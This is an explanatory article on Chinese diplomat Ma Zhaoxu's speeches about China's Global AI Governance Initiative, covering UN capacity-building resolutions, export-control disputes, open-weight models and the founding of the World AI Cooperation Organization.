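# Ma Zhaoxu's statements on China's Global AI Governance Initiative

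## Ma Zhaoxu and the initiative he presents

Ma Zhaoxu is China's Executive Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs. Between July 2024 and September 2025, he spoke for China at international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) in Shanghai, Beijing and New York. He discussed AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to steer the technology. He drew mainly on the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. Ma's central arguments are that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing it, and that AI should be "people-centred" and stay under human control.

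Ma joined the foreign ministry in 1987 and became its head spokesman in January 2009. He was ambassador to Australia from 2013 to 2016, then represented China at the UN, first in Geneva and from January 2018 in New York. In July 2019 he returned to Beijing as a vice minister responsible for international organizations, international economic affairs and arms control. Since January 2023 he has been Executive Vice Minister. He runs the ministry's daily business and has the rank of a full minister, but still works under Foreign Minister Wang Yi. His responsibilities as vice minister probably explain why he handles AI, since China has pursued the subject largely through UN bodies and military AI is partly an arms control question.

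Ma speaks on these occasions as an official. He began his April 2026 remarks in Bangkok "on behalf of the Chinese government" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu, Executive Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2026), and he routinely credits the ideas he presents to Xi. His words therefore count as statements of policy. An outside reader cannot separate his own views from the policy or tell how much of it he helped to write.

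### The text of the Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade (People's Daily, 2024). The official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is dated 20 October 2023. It has a short preamble, in which China asks countries to give development and security equal weight, and eleven points, which are listed below in their original order.

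1. AI development should be people-centred. Its goal is the common well-being of humanity and the progress of civilization, on condition that it keeps society safe and respects people's rights and interests. China also backs the use of AI for sustainable development, including work on climate change and biodiversity.
2. Anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. China opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order.
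3. AI should be "for good": consistent with applicable international law and with what China calls the common values of humanity (peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom). Countries should work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized crime. All of them, major powers especially, should be cautious and responsible with military AI.
4. Every country, large or small, strong or weak, and whatever its social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. China encourages shared knowledge and open-source technology. It opposes ideological lines and exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers or cut supply chains.
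5. China wants a system for testing AI and grading its risks, with management that varies by type and level of risk. Organizations that develop AI should make it more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of data, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The results should be open to audit, supervision and tracing.
6. Countries should gradually build up laws that protect privacy and data security in AI research and use.
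7. Developers should avoid bias and discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or sex, from data collection through to the finished product.
8. Ethics should come first, with guidelines, ethics reviews, accountability and clear limits on the responsibilities and powers of everyone involved.
9. Countries should proceed gradually, by wide participation and consensus. They should share risk assessments and good practice while fully respecting differences between national policies.
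10. Countries should develop technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against the risks of AI.
11. Developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice, with equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all, and with aid to close the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it. China supports discussion, within the UN framework, of an international institution for AI governance.

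The initiative is not binding. Its text has no signatories, deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. It also names no country, even in the passages opposing blocs and coercive measures.

Some of the Initiative's wording is narrower than a quick paraphrase would suggest. The equal right in the fourth point belongs to countries, not to people or companies. The duty to keep AI under human control falls on the organizations that develop it, and appears in the same sentence as explainability and data quality. The passage on armed forces calls only for caution and responsibility. On the UN, China committed itself to supporting a discussion about setting up an institution, not to supporting the institution itself. The phrase "main channel", which Ma later used for the UN's role, does not appear in the Initiative.

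In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), a speech given in Shanghai in July 2025, Ma repeated parts of the Initiative's preamble almost word for word, including its reference to unpredictable risks and its description of AI governance as a task common to all countries. But he was selective about the Initiative's eleven points. Neither that speech nor the one he gave in New York on 25 September 2025 covers privacy, bias or ethics review. Together, the two speeches give the impression that the Initiative is about relations between states, although fewer than half of its points are.

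In the New York case, part of the reason is that Ma built the speech around a different proposal with a very similar name, the Global Governance Initiative. Xi put it forward in September 2025 at a summit in Tianjin, and it concerns the reform of global governance in general, not AI specifically. In his New York *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma named the two separately, then set out five principles for AI under the broader proposal: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions".

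### The speeches

The table lists Ma's speeches about AI, followed by four later ones on regional economic cooperation that include a passage on AI. Two of the events were workshops on AI capacity building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions they need to develop, use and govern AI. The World AI Conference (WAIC) takes place every year in Shanghai and has been held together with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance since 2024. Details about the audiences of the first three speeches come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), Global Times' *China, UN aim to bridge global AI development gap through capacity building* (2024) and China Daily (2025).

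| Date | Place | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Shanghai | WAIC's main forum on AI governance; officials, heads of international organizations, business leaders and researchers attended the conference |
| 3 September 2024 | Shanghai, by video | First Workshop on AI Capacity Building: representatives of nearly 40 countries, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present |
| 12 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building: 37 representatives of 35 developing countries |
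| 26 July 2025 | Shanghai | High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance |
| 24 September 2025 | UN Headquarters, New York | Security Council high-level meeting on AI and international peace and security |
| 25 September 2025 | New York | UN meeting to launch the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states |
| 12 December 2025 | Shenzhen | Senior officials of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) |
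| 20 April 2026 | Bangkok | UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) |
| 18 May 2026 | Shanghai | APEC senior officials |
| 27 August 2026 | Dalian | APEC senior officials |

### Full texts, summaries and titles

These speeches are not all equally well documented. The ministry has published complete English texts of Ma's two workshop addresses, *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2024) and *Developing AI for Good and for All to Answer the Call* (2025). It has done the same for the speeches of 26 July and 25 September 2025 and the four later ones.

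The July 2024 speech is known from news reports, such as one on the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) summarizes the Security Council speech, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is a transcript of the whole meeting. Speech recognition software produced the transcript, and the UN does not treat it as an official record.

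The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summaries are reliable for the gist of a speech but less so for its wording. In the full text of the July 2025 speech, Ma supported the UN as "the main channel in AI governance". The ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), reports that he supported the UN "in playing the core role".

The two versions of the 25 September speech differ more. In the full text, Ma wanted to prevent AI "from becoming an instrument of hegemony". In the shorter version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), he opposed its use "as a tool to maintain hegemony", which implies that somebody already has hegemony. The shorter version also leaves out any mention of the Initiative and his warning against "overstretching"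 the concept of national security.

Some of these differences may reflect only the choices of two translators, so an argument about Chinese policy should not depend on a single English word from a summary. The full text is more reliable where one exists.

His title also varies, although his job did not change. The Chinese term for his rank can be translated as either "vice minister" or "deputy minister", and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses both. On its web page listing economic diplomacy events, the ministry calls him "Vice Foreign Minister" in a notice of the Bangkok session in April 2026, "Executive Vice Minister" above the text of his speech there, and "Deputy Foreign Minister" in August.

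### Who spoke on AI in 2026

Ma continued to discuss AI in 2026, but mostly as a source of economic growth. China was that year's host of APEC, a forum for economic cooperation around the Pacific, and Ma addressed its senior officials several times. At their first meeting, in Shenzhen in December 2025, he urged more consensus on AI and the digital economy to close "the digital and intelligence gap" in the region (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Ceremony*, 2025). In Shanghai in May, he proposed a road map for growth through AI and called for aligned technical standards (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*, May 2026). In Dalian in August, he promised draft outcome documents on AI and the digital economy for the leaders' meeting in November (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*, August 2026). The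 leaders did endorse a statement on using digital and emerging technologies for jobs and prosperity. Wang Yi, rather than Ma, presented it to the press, according to Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026).

Ma mentioned the Initiative in only one of his three speeches in 2026, the one in Bangkok. He listed it among China's contributions to international cooperation on innovation, and invited countries in the region to take part in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body China was then preparing to set up. He did not mention human control of AI in any of the three speeches, or in Shenzhen in December 2025. These were economic meetings, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

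Within four weeks of Ma's last UN speech on AI, other officials began speaking for the ministry at meetings devoted to the subject. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) reports that Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, opened the next capacity-building workshop on 20 October 2025. Sun also took questions at the press conference for the 2026 WAIC, and in August 2026 addressed a meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an alongside the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed.

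Xi gave the keynote at the 2026 WAIC. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, who is junior to Ma, spoke for the ministry at the High-Level Meeting on 18 July. Representatives of around 80 countries and international organizations attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). At the end of that month, Liu watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign the agreement founding WAICO (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In September he opened another capacity-building workshop, at Peking University. In October Wang Yi called on China and the United States to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

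Ma remained in office and publicly active. On 22 and 23 July 2026 he was in the United States for talks with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau and other officials. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Visits the United States* (2026) does not mention AI, but it is only one paragraph long, so the subject may still have come up. The most likely explanation for the new division of labour is that APEC took up much of Ma's year and the ministry now had an official who worked only on AI.

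Ma, Sun and Liu delivered much the same message. In July 2024, Ma opposed attempts to monopolize AI resources, according to the Belt and Road Portal. In Xi'an two years later, Sun warned against letting "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" do so, according to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026). Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026) quotes Liu using nearly the same words at Peking University. Sun also called for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits", a phrase that appears in the ministry's summary of Ma's speech in New York on 25 September 2025. Such close repetition suggests that all three were working from agreed language.

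## An equal right to develop AI

Ma argues that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Many developing countries cannot yet make much use of that right because they lack the infrastructure, skills and money. He concludes that more advanced countries should help them, and that no country should obstruct another by hoarding the technology or cutting off supplies. A government can accept only part of this argument, as the United States did in July 2024 when it co-sponsored China's UN resolution on helping developing countries but kept the controls on chip exports that China regards as obstruction.

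### The July 2024 speech in Shanghai

Ma argued for an equal right to develop AI at WAIC's main forum on AI governance. The main record of the speech is a few sentences in Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024). Xinhua quotes him as saying that all countries, large or small, rich or poor, and under any social system, have "an inherent right to the equitable advancement and application of AI". The rest of the account is mostly paraphrase. Ma opposed attempts to monopolize AI resources, dictate rules unilaterally and form alliances that shut others out. He also denounced malicious interference in other countries' initiatives.

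The quotation is close to the Initiative's fourth point, and "inherent" and "equitable" may only be the translator's choices. Xinhua does not report Ma citing any treaty, and the Initiative is not binding, so this is a political claim, not an established legal right. The claim could mean only that no country may forbid another to build or use AI, which few governments would dispute, or it could mean that a country with advanced chips or models may not refuse to sell them, which is a much larger demand.

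In his address to the first capacity-building workshop two months later, Ma said that developing countries had yet to benefit fully from AI and that the "AI divide" was making development more uneven. This is the least controversial part of his argument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that AI's opportunities were unfairly distributed and that many countries had not really benefited, according to SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), a notice from Shanghai's economic commission.

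### What the General Assembly agreed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in March 2024 that China would bring a resolution on AI capacity building to the UN, according to China Daily's *Wang Yi warns against creating AI barriers*. The General Assembly draft of 25 June listed 28 sponsors, including China but no Western countries. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 1 July, according to the UN press release *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. By then the list of sponsors had grown to 143 states, according to Wang (2024) in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. The United States joined at the last minute, Zhang (2024) reports in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*.

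The resolution passed by consensus, which means that no member insisted on a vote. Some of the 193 members may still disagree with parts of it, and it is not binding on any of them.

Ma described the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) as a call for policy exchanges, technical support, financial assistance, personnel training and joint research. The resolution includes all five, but its wording is softer than his summary. The Assembly "encourages" states to take these steps, in particular developed countries and those developing countries "in a position to do so", which plainly include China. It set no funding amounts or training targets. It wanted technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse, and joint laboratories are voluntary. The only task with a timetable was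 a report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face.

The resolution contains no equal right to AI either. In the preamble, the Assembly emphasized that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, while respecting intellectual property. An opportunity is weaker than a right, and the reference to intellectual property protects the companies that own the technology. China got wide support for its diagnosis of the problem and for more aid, but the resolution left out the Initiative's language against technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

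The UN General Assembly had already adopted a US-led resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The table compares the two resolutions. The US text's co-sponsor count comes from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
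| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | 143, including the United States |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Safeguards | Detailed: testing before deployment, reporting of flaws and incidents, labels for AI-generated content, human oversight | General: respect for human rights, measures against bias |
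| Military AI | Not covered | Not covered |

Ma called the Chinese resolution the first document on AI capacity building to pass by consensus. That is fair if he meant a document devoted entirely to the subject. But in March the Assembly had already adopted a US text that covered capacity building among other subjects. In it, the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide and called for funding, training and access to technology for developing countries.

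The larger difference is over human rights. In March the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The July resolution has several references to human rights but nothing so specific.

Each government presented the July result as a success for its own approach. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said the two resolutions complemented each other and thanked the United States for its "positive role". A spokesman for the US mission said negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to "further the vision and approach the US set out in March", according to LatestLY's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The wording partly supports the American account, since the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of the US resolution, recurs throughout the Chinese one. Most of the bargaining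 must have happened before China submitted its draft of 25 June, which is almost identical to the final text.

Bloomberg (2024) saw the resolution as important mainly because China and the United States are competing to write the rules for AI. That may be why it mattered to those two governments, but it explains other governments' interest less well. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of both texts, which suggests that they wanted the help and did not much mind who led the effort.

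### Promises and follow-up

"China not only proposes ideas but also follows with action," Ma told the first workshop. China made its main promises a few weeks later, on 25 September 2024, when Wang announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. He announced it at a meeting on AI capacity building that China and Zambia hosted during the General Assembly's high-level week. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations attended, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

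The plan sets out five goals, which cover infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, literacy and training, data, and safety, followed by ten actions for China. *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the full text. Nine of the ten actions are offers that begin by saying China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as build infrastructure and laboratories or develop language data with other countries. The plan includes no budget, and its only promise with both a number and a date is that China would hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

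The workshops are the best-documented part of the follow-up. China and the UN ran the first over four days in September 2024, before the plan existed. The second, in May 2025, lasted six days, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*. The third was in Shanghai in October 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted officials from more than 20 countries there, compared with nearly 40 at the first and 35 at the second.

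That makes three numbered workshops with about ten weeks left before the deadline. China may still have met its target of ten, because the target also covered seminars, and other ministries or universities may have held some that count towards it.

The workshops' results are harder to judge. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) describes visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, as well as cultural activities. It also quotes Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry, who called three workshops in little over a year "remarkably fast" and saw them as a sign that China was doing more than talking. His view carries some weight because he had also visited China that May, but he was speaking as a guest to his hosts. The official accounts list who came and what they saw, but do not report whether anyone later built a system,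 wrote a national strategy or secured funding as a result.

At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of countries that promote a shared cause. Wang proposed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building at the September 2024 meeting, and China and Zambia set it up together. In May 2025 Ma told the Tsinghua workshop that many of the countries present were members, but he gave no number. He described the group as a place to build consensus and cooperation, and did not mention any project it had completed.

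China also launched an AI development and cooperation centre with the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2024, according to Fudan University's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*. In July 2025 Ma said China would also use WAICO to carry out the resolution and the Action Plan. Funding is the weak point, for other countries as well as China. UN members asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. He has submitted his report on the options, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, but that is only an early step towards a fund.

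Backer, a legal scholar, argues that the plan puts China at the centre of a UN-based system. This is his stronger objection, since China is the provider in all ten actions. He also argues that the plan leaves out cooperation among rich countries by listing only North–South, South–South and "triangular" cooperation. This objection is weak because the list begins with "including", and the General Assembly used the same formula in the resolution that the United States co-sponsored.

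### The restrictions Ma opposes

Ma named no country in the passages Xinhua reported from July 2024. Wang had been more direct at the March 2024 press conference, where he warned against "building a small yard with high fence" in AI, according to China Daily. The phrase comes from Biden administration officials, who used it to describe strict controls on a small number of sensitive technologies.

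On the day the resolution passed, Fu criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that the US measures were out of line with the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Zhang discusses Fu's remarks alongside the export controls that the United States has imposed since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, so the controls are the most likely target of Ma's complaint about monopolized resources. Xinhua's brief paraphrase doesn't make clear which alliances Ma was complaining about.

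China has continued to raise this objection since the Biden administration ended. In New York in September 2025, Ma warned against "overstretching" national security, and Xi used the same word in Shanghai in July 2026 (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

When the US Commerce Department announced the chip controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced computing to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The same chip can train a model for a hospital or for an army, and the seller has little means of checking how the buyer uses it after delivery. From Washington's perspective, then, the controls are ordinary security policy. But they also hold back Chinese hospitals, universities and companies with no military connection.

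The UN resolutions cannot settle this dispute. Both exclude military AI, which is the focus of the American case. The call for an open business environment applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and each government can claim its measures are compatible with that.

Ma's argument has a gap here too. The chip controls mainly restrict China, but he argues for the equal right largely on behalf of poorer countries. In the resolution, the General Assembly identified a lack of connectivity and skills as a fundamental challenge for many of these countries. Lifting controls on exports to China would not directly give Zambia more engineers or better networks, though it could help indirectly if Chinese companies used the chips to make better or cheaper models and then shared them.

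### DeepSeek and open models

Ma's argument is most practical when it concerns sharing models. At Tsinghua in May 2025, Ma praised the Chinese AI model DeepSeek for its "open-source nature, low cost and high performance", and said it had set a new paradigm for AI development worldwide. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model.

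In the same speech he called AI a common asset of mankind and "not a game reserved for the wealthy nations or the rich people". Open models can help widen access. A university in a developing country could adapt one to a local language and keep its data on its own computers, without paying to train a model from scratch or depending on a foreign company's servers. DeepSeek also helped Ma politically, because a Chinese company had made a breakthrough despite the US controls and he could offer the result to other countries as a benefit of openness.

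Open weights do not remove the divide, however. A large model still needs expensive hardware and people who can maintain it, and a company that publishes one model may keep the next to itself. Open weights also carry safety risks, because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. The General Assembly noted both the benefits and the potential risks of open models in its capacity-building resolution, but Ma mentioned only benefits in his remarks on DeepSeek.

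### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

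The exemption protects much of what Ma praised at Tsinghua. Models that Chinese companies have already released would stay available, and nobody would need Beijing's permission to use them. The availability of future models is less certain because they would still need a simplified licence, which the government could refuse or delay.

The distinction between deployment and online access matters for developing countries. A ministry in Africa could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, on the supplier's servers, but might need a licence from Beijing to run it on its own computers. The draft would therefore restrict the arrangement that gives a country the most independence from suppliers.

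If the equal right means that no country may withhold advanced AI from another, the draft violates it just as the US chip controls do. China has usually avoided committing itself to such a strict rule. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published on the day of Ma's July 2025 speech, supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". The complaint about "overstretching" national security also implies that some security limits are legitimate. On that reading, China and the United States agree that a government may withhold sensitive AI technology, but disagree about how much of it is sensitive and who should be denied it.

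Beijing could still argue that its draft lists technologies without singling out a country, unlike Washington's chip controls. That defence will be easier to judge once the list is final and there is a record of which countries' buyers get licences.

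## The United Nations as the main channel

Ma wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, but he did not define the phrase in his 2025 speeches. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, give the clearest definition in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026), based on Chinese diplomatic statements and what the UN already does. They write that the main channel connects scattered efforts to govern AI, aligns their norms and provides public safeguards, while other organizations cooperate with it.

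On this definition, the UN would not be a regulator with binding powers. Ma's two speeches fit that reading, since he did not ask for a UN agency that could license AI models, inspect companies or penalize governments. The UN also would not be the only venue for AI diplomacy, and China already talks to other governments elsewhere. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees this as a sign that China will discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN, the venue it has traditionally preferred.

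The phrase "main channel" first appeared in China's official documents in the declaration issued at the 2024 WAIC, and Beijing used it again in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Ma used it twice on the day that plan came out, in his speech in Shanghai and in a meeting with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025). The word "main" leaves room for other channels, and most of the dispute about China's position concerns how much room it leaves and who runs those channels.

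### The five principles of September 2025

Ma gave his fullest account of what China wants from the UN in New York on 25 September 2025. Ma said that Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative was in full accord with the UN Charter, and set out five principles for AI under it:

1. Sovereign equality. Every country, whatever its size or wealth, should take part in decisions about AI and share the benefits. Governments should give developing countries more representation and a stronger voice.
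2. The international rule of law. States should uphold the UN Charter, resist "overstretching" national security and prevent AI from becoming an instrument of hegemony.
3. Multilateralism. States should support the UN as the main channel and coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The long-term goal is a global framework with broad agreement behind it.
4. A people-centred approach. AI should advance human civilization, and all countries should be able to use it for their own economic and social development.
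5. Real actions. Ma spoke here about China's own plans. It would support the Secretary-General's practical measures and carry out the capacity-building resolution and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024.

The third principle has the largest practical consequences, because common technical standards affect which products companies can sell and where. The second, on the rule of law, has less substance than its name suggests, because Ma proposed no new law on AI and cited no treaty apart from the 1945 UN Charter. His examples of what the rule of law requires repeat China's complaints about American export controls.

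As an example of real action, Ma cited the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, which China had announced two days earlier. It covers public welfare, science, industry, culture and training, according to Jiang and Jiang. Ma also said that China's year-old capacity-building plan had already helped people around the world by improving healthcare, crop yields and disaster warnings, but he gave no figures and named no projects.

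### The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel

Ma spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had agreed the dialogue's terms in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Ma called the dialogue and the panel a significant step forward for global AI governance and important platforms for building consensus.

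The panel assesses AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It has 40 members from a wide range of regions and disciplines, according to *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), another Fudan study. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society use the Dialogue to discuss how to respond to such findings. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can impose rules.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and produced little that governments would have to act on. Participants discussed the panel's work. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report and a meeting in New York in 2027. Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, said the meeting's "overriding message" was that technology must serve people, a principle few governments would dispute.

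The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) argues that UN processes of this kind cannot lead to binding law on AI, and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The second point matters more, because the obstacle is that too few governments want a treaty on AI. The UN can make binding law in neighbouring fields. In December 2024, for example, the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, which Jiang and Jiang describe as legally binding.

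Jiang and Jiang support the UN's role but point out its weaknesses. Many offices with overlapping duties share responsibility for AI and can end up competing with each other. Most of the UN's instruments are voluntary guidelines, so it is often unclear whether anyone follows them. The need for consensus also keeps sensitive subjects off the agenda. Jiang and Jiang warn that if the UN limits itself to civilian AI, it may reach only a minimal consensus that holds back more effective governance.

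### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

WAICO is the hardest case for China's claim that the UN should be the main channel. Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organization on the morning of 26 July 2025, at the opening of WAIC, and Ma explained it that afternoon. He gave it three goals:

- Cooperation on innovation. WAICO would match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and remove barriers to the movement of resources across borders.
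- Inclusive development. It would help countries of the Global South build their capacity, so that all developing countries benefit equally from AI.
- Collaborative governance. It would coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually form "a broadly agreed global AI governance framework".

Ma also said that WAICO would follow the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, support the UN as the main channel and "complement the efforts" of the UN and its specialized agencies. In New York two months later, he said China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue.

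Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Of the 29 founders, ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

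Eight more countries, including Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, signed on 30 and 31 July, Fudan University reported. The total had reached 38 by September, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The United States and the European Union have not joined. Any state can join, but Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested because it already has its own binding AI rules.

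According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its tasks include capacity building, joint research, support for open-source AI and the coordination of "governance rules and technical standards". It has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of all members. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

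China therefore has no veto under the voting rules Magliveras describes. If all 29 founders ratified, 20 would make a quorum and as few as 14 could pass a decision. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just under two-thirds.) But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Until more countries ratified, two could form a quorum and make decisions for WAICO. Magliveras fears that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement, though the problem would disappear if most signatories ratified quickly.

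WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other organizations, and earn revenue from joint projects. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates standards for its own products. The Council would have to approve the money, which must not distort WAICO's purposes.

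### Whether WAICO competes with the UN

Ma's own words can be used to argue that WAICO competes with the UN. In July 2025 he gave WAICO the task of coordinating strategies, rules and standards and gradually forming a global framework. In September he described this task in almost the same words, but added the principle of multilateralism and had just named the UN as the main channel. If both organizations are to build the global framework, one will have to defer to the other when they disagree, and Ma did not say which.

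WAICO also departs from the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. China then proposed WAICO, invited interested countries to help prepare it, and hosted the signing in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The agreement includes a duty to promote convergence with the UN process, but Magliveras mentions no provision that gives the UN a say in WAICO's decisions.

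Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 takes the objection further in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views. Caster argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing forums, by training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards until China's approach looks like normal international practice. Its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. Caster worries most about "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space, which Caster says means deference to state control of information.

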